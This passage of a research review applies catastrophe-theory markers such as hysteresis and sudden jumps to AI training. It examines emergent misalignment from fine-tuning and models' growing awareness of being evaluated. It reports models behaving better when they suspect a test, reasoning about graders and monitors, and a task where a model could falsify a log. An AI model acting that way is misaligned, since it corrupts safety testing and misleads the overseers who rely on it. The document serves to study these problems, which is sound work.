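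Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two of the models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. In one run of the larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap in alignment scores stayed near zero until step 8 of 40, then grew sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93% of the coding task. But each run had only about eight checkpoints, so a smooth climb over several steps could look like a jump.

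The split between affected and unaffected models is also not clear-cut. A gap of 1.34 points on the ten-point scale was not significant in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, while a gap of 1.02 was significant in a run of Qwen3-235B. The change was not always late. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, typically before they had learned half of the task. Many of the test questions concerned safety and harm, so they were closer to medical advice than to code.

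### Reversing the misalignment

Several teams have shown that a little further training on good examples can undo the misalignment. To find out whether earlier training has a lasting effect on the model, Rao and colleagues trained the same model on risky advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They tested every 25th checkpoint with eight harmless questions, sampling 50 answers to each.

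In Rao and colleagues' experiment, an apparent case of extreme hysteresis came mainly from a difference in the data. At first, the model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and then stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model became misaligned a second time.

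Even without this flaw, the experiment would not have fully tested hysteresis, because it switched from entirely risky to entirely safe advice instead of changing the share of risky advice in small steps.

### Reorganisation or a threshold

Emergent misalignment may occur because the model reorganises around a different persona. Miles Wang and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that the activity of an internal feature for a toxic persona best predicted misalignment. The sharp turn that Turner and colleagues reported would fit this explanation if other teams could reproduce it reliably.

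On the other reading, something inside the model changes smoothly, and the behaviour appears once that change crosses a threshold. The usual scoring would make such a change look more abrupt than it is. Rao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it is coherent and an AI judge gives it less than 30 points out of 100 for alignment. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and their average falls steadily from 90 to 30. When the average reaches 60, halfway down, only about 0.1% of answers score below 30. The share is 2% at an average of 50, 16% at 40 and 50% at 30. But scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because Schreiber and Goldstein averaged the scores without a cut-off and still saw a late, steep change in DeepSeek-V3.1.

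Intermediate outcomes favour the view that the change is smooth. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o with a learning rate at 3% of its usual value, the alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model retained 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. This outcome would be unlikely if there were two well-separated states, unless the average combined a few very harmful answers with many normal ones. The distribution of scores for individual answers would show whether it did.

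Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched more directly for a second stable state. They varied the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task to see whether some runs would reach an equal or lower training loss while remaining clearly better aligned. They found no strong examples. They could also predict the fine-tuned model's alignment scores on particular questions from the model's internal activity before any harmful training. A second state that their schedules failed to reach could still exist, but both results suggest that the starting model and the data largely determine the outcome.

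## What a flag test of an AI system would require

No published study appears to have tested a trained AI system for all eight catastrophe flags, or proposed doing so. A few experiments have tested for one or two of them.

*Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) reports the clearest hysteresis in a trained network. An energy-based model learns which patterns are probable in its training data and can generate new ones. During training, the generated patterns split into two clusters. The researchers then added a field that favoured one cluster, and varied the field. The patterns stayed in the old cluster for a while after the field had begun to favour the other, which produced hysteresis loops. In the cusp model's terms, the learned connections set the splitting variable and the field was the normal variable.

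*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) reports critical slowing down in generated text. The control variable was temperature, a setting that makes a language model's choice of words more random when raised. The researchers tracked how probable a proper noun was at each position in the text. This probability eventually settled at a steady level, but took longer at intermediate temperatures. Before the model was trained, the probability settled quickly at every temperature. The result concerns recovery time, as the flag requires, but slowing down can also occur in a system with only one stable state.

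*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) came closest to a flag test of a language model's training. The control variable was β, a setting in a method that trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B from the same starting point at 13 values of β, then measured how much more probability the model assigned to right answers than to wrong ones on three reasoning problems. This score was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 and negative at the other ten values, including 0.009. Pollanen interprets this as a narrow band with sharp edges, but random variation around a smooth hump could easily produce these changes of sign. The six scores for β from 0.008 to 0.020 all lie between −0.06 and 0.16, and the standard deviation between random seeds was about 0.13 at β = 0.006.

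For the hysteresis test, Pollanen trained one group of models for 200 steps at β = 0.01. A second group trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. The average scores were 0.29 and −0.12, a significant difference over five seeds. But the second group also trained for twice as long, which may itself have lowered its score. A third group with 400 steps at 0.01 would have shown whether it did.

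### The flags across the cases

The table brings together the main results for children, adults and networks.

| Flag | Found in | Sought without success in | What a smooth process would show | How to measure it in a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Conservation, balance scale, analogies | False belief; McClelland's original network | The same, if tests are too far apart | Change the control in small steps, smallest where the score moves fastest |
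| Bimodality | Conservation, balance scale, analogies; language models that differ only in seed | Large addition networks near the grokking threshold | Two peaks while some individuals are ahead of others | Train many replicates at one control value, then train them longer |
| Inaccessibility | Balance scale; one adult's finger movements | Ungrokking | Few middle scores, if the climb is quick | Start copies in the gap and see whether they leave it |
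| Hysteresis | Apparent motion, speed against accuracy, energy-based models; a few children on the balance scale | Clay rolls; McClelland's original network | A loop caused by slow response or carry-over | Sweep the control up and down at several speeds |
| Divergence | No clear case | Balance scale | Small differences that stay small or grow gradually | Make two copies, nudge one, and raise the splitting variable in both |
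| Critical slowing down | Finger movements, generated text; perhaps analogies | Abrupt ice-age climate changes, though this is disputed | Slower recovery on the steep part of the curve | Disturb copies and time their return |
| Divergence of linear response | Indirect signs in conservation training | No direct test in these cases | Larger responses on the steep part of the curve | Apply the same small, lasting change at each control value |
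| Anomalous variance | Finger movements, analogies, infants' looking | Two of three measures in conservation | Higher variance on the steep part of the curve | Compare replicates, and repeated answers from one checkpoint |

Divergence and divergence of linear response are the least documented flags, partly because both require comparisons that are hard to make in children. No two children are nearly identical, and nobody can find out how the same child would have developed without a disturbance. With a neural network, a researcher can save a checkpoint, change one copy slightly and leave another alone.

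### What is harder with models

Models can be copied, reset, retrained and probed inside, but training time, like age, is not a control variable. Even a dense series of checkpoints from one run therefore shows only how quickly the behaviour changed. A network can also get worse at one thing while improving overall, as the models did on "Mrs Potter" when induction heads formed. A temporary rise in errors during training therefore does not by itself establish a switch between competing stable states, although *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* treats it as diagnostic of one.

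The cusp model also assumes that behaviour settles before the control variable has changed much. Developers often stop training a language model when the computing budget runs out, whether or not the model's behaviour has settled. A researcher who compares two control values after equal amounts of training may therefore be comparing models that are still changing. To check, the researcher can train some copies at each value for two or four times as long and see whether their scores keep changing.

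The largest runs are too expensive to repeat, but a developer could branch one at a saved checkpoint and repeat a short stretch with different seeds. This could show whether the outcome was already settled at that checkpoint, but not what a different start would have led to.

### Choosing what to vary and what to measure

The control variable has to change in small steps and in both directions. In a finished model, it could be the strength of a cue in the prompt or the strength of steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity without changing its connections. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) varies steering strength to map where models' behaviour changes when their output is fed back to them as input. Strong steering can damage a model. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering at 1% of the typical size of the internal activity was the strongest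 that kept multiplication accuracy within five points of normal.

During training, the control could be the share of one kind of example in the data, or the penalty on large connection strengths. Some theory supports using the penalty. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* presents calculations in which a very small network shows hysteresis when the penalty is weak, and the jump disappears when the penalty is strong. Weakening the penalty would then act like raising the splitting variable in the cusp model.

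The score should be graded, so that all-or-nothing marking does not create a jump. It should also differ from the quantity that training minimises. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* shows that the lowest achievable training loss, including the penalty, cannot jump. Under the Maxwell convention, a network switches where two valleys are equally deep, so its loss is the same just before and after the switch, even if it now solves the task in a completely different way.

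With too few seeds, a researcher can miss a rare state. If one run in ten ends in a second state, five runs will miss it 59% of the time, and 50 runs only 0.5% of the time. Running 50 seeds per value is practical for small networks and for short fine-tuning of medium-sized ones.

### Sweeping up and down

In a sweep, each stage of training starts from the connections that the previous stage produced. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a sweep of the penalty with networks that start afresh at each value. The fresh networks lost their accuracy at a weaker penalty than the swept ones, and near the threshold only some of them lost it. This suggests two stable states, but a fresh network differs from one that has already lost its accuracy. The full test would start with networks that have lost their accuracy and gradually weaken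 the penalty.

Sweeping slowly does not remove every false loop. Take reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In a simple model, the share p of answers that show some habit changes as

dp/dt = r p(1 − p),

where r is the extra reward that the habit earns. This is the Verhulst equation again. If r is negative, the only stable share is 0, and if r is positive, it is 1. The log-odds of the habit, ln(p/(1 − p)), change at the rate r.

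If r rises steadily from −1 to 1, starting from p = 0.5, the log-odds fall until r reaches zero and then take just as long to climb back, so the habit returns to 50% only when r = 1. If r then falls at the same speed, the habit drops back to 50% only when r = −1. The loop is two units wide at any speed, although no value of r other than zero has more than one stable state.

*Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reviews Anatoly Neishtadt's general version of this result. When a control slowly passes the point where a state becomes unstable, the system stays near that state for a number of steps inversely proportional to the speed of the sweep. The control therefore moves about as far during the delay in a slow sweep as in a fast one.

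Changing the range of the sweep exposes such a loop. If r goes from −2 to 2, the loop becomes four units wide, whereas the jumps in a noise-free cusp stay at the same control values. Randomness also helps, because the loop then narrows as the sweep slows. If the model always shows the habit in at least 1 and at most 999 of every 1,000 answers, the switches come at about r = ±0.37 when r changes by 0.01 per unit of time, and at about ±0.12 when the sweep is ten times slower.

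### Disturbing the model

To test recovery, a researcher could briefly fine-tune a copy of the system on examples that push it the other way, return it to the original conditions and measure how long its score takes to recover. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, which switched off parts of a training procedure and later restored them. Networks recovered if they had deteriorated gradually, but those that had collapsed did not recover within eight epochs. That would fit a second stable state, but eight epochs may have been too few.

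The test must include undisturbed runs for comparison. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) studied language models that repeatedly continued their own text. With nothing inserted, 35% of the texts switched to a different pattern. Inserting about 40 tokens raised the share to roughly half, and longer insertions never raised it above about 67%.

Without a disturbance, researchers can estimate slowing down from autocorrelation, as *Major depression as a complex dynamic system* (2016) did with simulated patients. Autocorrelation is less useful during training, because steadily rising scores are autocorrelated too.

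### Carry-over within a conversation

A finished model cannot show hysteresis if every question starts a new conversation because, as in McClelland's original network, earlier questions cannot affect later answers. Such a test can reveal a steep response or two clusters of answers, but a hysteresis loop requires something that carries over, such as the connections during training or the text so far in a conversation.

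*Complex systems research in Psychology*, a textbook, illustrates carry-over with a business card held between two fingers. The card returns to the middle after a sideways push, unless the fingers squeeze it so that it bends, in which case it stays on the side it was pushed to. The equivalent with a language model is to steer it for a while, stop, and see whether the behaviour lasts.

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) reports such an experiment. The researchers made models switch language by acting on a single neuron, and in 83% to 100% of cases the models kept to the new language after the intervention ended. The change persisted because of the text already written in the new language, not because of the neuron, so it is not evidence of a second stable state in the network. When the researchers gave a model an opening in the other language without acting on the neuron, it continued in that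 language on 11 of 12 prompts. With a normal opening, it never did.

The same thing could produce a false loop in a test of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a prompt contains a cue suggesting a test, with strength c from 0 to 1. After each turn, the model's suspicion s is the average of the current cue strength and its previous suspicion, which remains visible in the conversation. If the cue is held fixed, s settles at c, so each cue strength has only one stable state. The model treats the task as a test when s is above 0.5.

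| Cue strength | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Treated as a test | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The model begins to treat the task as a test when the cue reaches 0.8 and stops only when it falls to 0.2. If each cue were repeated for five turns and only the last turn counted, both switches would occur between 0.4 and 0.6, and the hysteresis would disappear.

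*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) shows the effect in software. The researchers gave an AI agent a stored mood and varied its inertia. There was no loop without the stored mood, but with it the loop's area grew from 4.4 to 21.2 as inertia increased.

Repetition will not remove every loop, because the model's earlier answers in a conversation can reinforce its later ones, as learning during the test could in children. A researcher can check for this by replacing the earlier answers with neutral ones, or with answers from a conversation that swept the other way. If the loop disappears or reverses, the text caused it. The conversation may then really have two stable states, but that would not show whether the ability arose by a jump during training.

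### Evaluation awareness

Safety tests are meant to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported a large rise in this evaluation awareness during a training run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) also discusses that run, part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. The share of answers on alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be undergoing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

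Two readings cannot show how the change happened. If the share rose in a straight line, it was 11.3% halfway through. If the log-odds rose evenly, it was 6.8%. If the share jumped, it was either still 2% or already 20.6%. A reading at the halfway point would help distinguish these cases. The two readings also come from one run, and only training time separates them.

An average share of 20.6% could mean that the model raises the possibility about a fifth of the time on every prompt, or that it always does so on a fifth of the prompts and never on the others. With 50 answers per prompt, most prompts would have between 5 and 16 such answers in the first case, and every prompt would have either none or 50 in the second. Neither result would establish bistability, because different prompts are different conditions.

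Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that the model did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly. It may have become more inclined to mention tests without becoming better at recognising them. They also tracked a broader category, reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, at more points in the run. This reasoning increased steadily in a task where the model could falsify a log, which is some evidence against a single jump, though for a different measure.

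*where we are on evaluation awareness* gives another two-point comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. This comparison is weaker still, because the readings come from different models.

### Awareness across checkpoints

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested OLMo 3, a family of models with published checkpoints, after four stages of training. The table gives the share of answers in which an AI judge saw any sign, however weak, that the model thought it was being tested.

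| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Training on preferred answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The largest relative rise came with fine-tuning, but the training data also changed abruptly at that point. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* found that 21% of sampled fine-tuning answers to safety prompts mentioned a possible test. A model that learns to imitate such answers will mention tests more often. Researchers can now see how fast these mentions increase by using the early OLMo 3 checkpoints released by cbai-eval-awareness, which cover steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 of fine-tuning.

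Awareness seems to rise more gradually during the later reinforcement learning stage. Over ten checkpoints, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* found that it rose by about half on average and fluctuated similarly across five sets of safety prompts. The paper also found a sharp fall after training on preferred answers, while Heidari and colleagues found a slight rise at that stage in the larger model. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so the shape of the curve depends on the measure.

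Internal measures can also give different results. Heidari and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. They found a usable one in all six models they studied, even after pretraining alone. But its strength on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations always below 0.19. A jump in a model's output therefore need not reflect a jump in its internal representations.

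### Awareness and model size

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that a similar internal direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones better in larger models. The increase was smooth and followed a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The analysis excluded Qwen models, which did not fit, because of concerns that they had already seen some test data.

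In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) included them and found no such law. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, six Qwen 2.5 models of increasing size scored 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75 and 0.73. The scores of three Gemma 2 models fell with size, from 0.76 to 0.66 to 0.59. With 400 test items, each score has a standard error of about 0.025, so the larger differences are probably real. Manek also checked for signs that the models had memorised the items and found none.

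In Manek's results, the layer with the strongest signal was near the end of the network in Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and near the beginning in those with 14 and 32 billion. This apparent jump could come from smooth changes in every layer's score, because a tiny change is enough to put one of two nearly equal layers ahead.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that smaller models recognise tests by the format of the prompt, while larger ones often reason about the situation. This difference resembles a change of rule on the balance scale, but comparing separately trained models could not detect hysteresis.

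### A flag test of evaluation awareness

Cue strength, meaning how strongly a prompt suggests a test, is a practical first control variable. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, and that removing certain instructions from the prompt eliminates it. Researchers could therefore write a series of prompts ranging in small steps from an ordinary request to an obvious exam, run each one many times in new conversations, and record a graded measure, such as the probability the model assigns to "this is a test". Two clusters of values for the same prompt would be worth investigating, while a single cluster that shifted gradually across the series would suggest a smooth response.

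Heidari and colleagues have already varied steering strength in steps of 0.2 and found that steering towards the test side made models mention tests more. However, they reported average scores, which cannot show whether the scores formed two clusters. One model also returned empty answers at some strengths.

To study how awareness develops, researchers would have to vary something in training, such as the share of fine-tuning answers that mention a test. They could raise this share from 0% to 20% in steps of two percentage points, then lower it again. With 30 replicates, this would take 630 short training stages. Other replicates would stay at 10% for the same total number of training steps, so that researchers would not mistake the effect of longer training for hysteresis, as may have happened in Pollanen's experiment. All tests would take place in new conversations.

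A flag test would most likely find no jump in a model trained to imitate examples, which should mention tests about as often as the examples do, whether that share is rising or falling. Reinforcement learning offers a better chance of finding one, because a rewarded habit becomes more common and so is rewarded more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found an effect of incentives in one task, where awareness rose significantly over training when high scores would block the model's deployment, but not when low scores would. A researcher could vary the share of training tasks on which thinking about the grader increases reward, raising and then lowering it over several ranges and speeds to rule out the delay described earlier. At each share, the researcher could also disturb copies of the model to see whether recovery slows before the habit takes hold.

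### Discontinuity and danger

An AI system can become dangerous without a jump in its development. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will see it misbehave on 9.8% of them. If it recognises 20.6%, they will see it misbehave on 7.9%, and if it recognises 90%, on only 1%. The error in the safety estimate depends on how many tests the model recognises, however gradually it learned to recognise them. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* makes the related point that a quantitative increase can produce a qualitatively new system without a sharp transition.

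A jump also doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous. A network that suddenly learns modular addition is harmless, and a jump could just as well make a model safer. Even a large change in a worrying kind of reasoning may not change behaviour. In one of the o3 tests, reasoning about oversight increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

Discontinuity affects how much warning developers get. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that very large jumps in performance appear rare, especially when researchers measure at closely spaced amounts of computation. It considers threshold effects the best argument for expecting such jumps in future, for example if a certain level of coherent reasoning made many abilities possible at once. But a smooth climb that starts and finishes between two safety tests gives no more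 warning than a jump. For planning tests, how fast performance changes relative to the time between tests matters more than the number of stable states.

The number of stable states matters more when developers want to undo a change. If a model becomes evaluation-aware after its training data changes, and there is only one stable state, restoring the old data mixture and training for long enough should remove the awareness. With hysteresis, developers might have to shift the mixture back well past its original point before the awareness disappeared.
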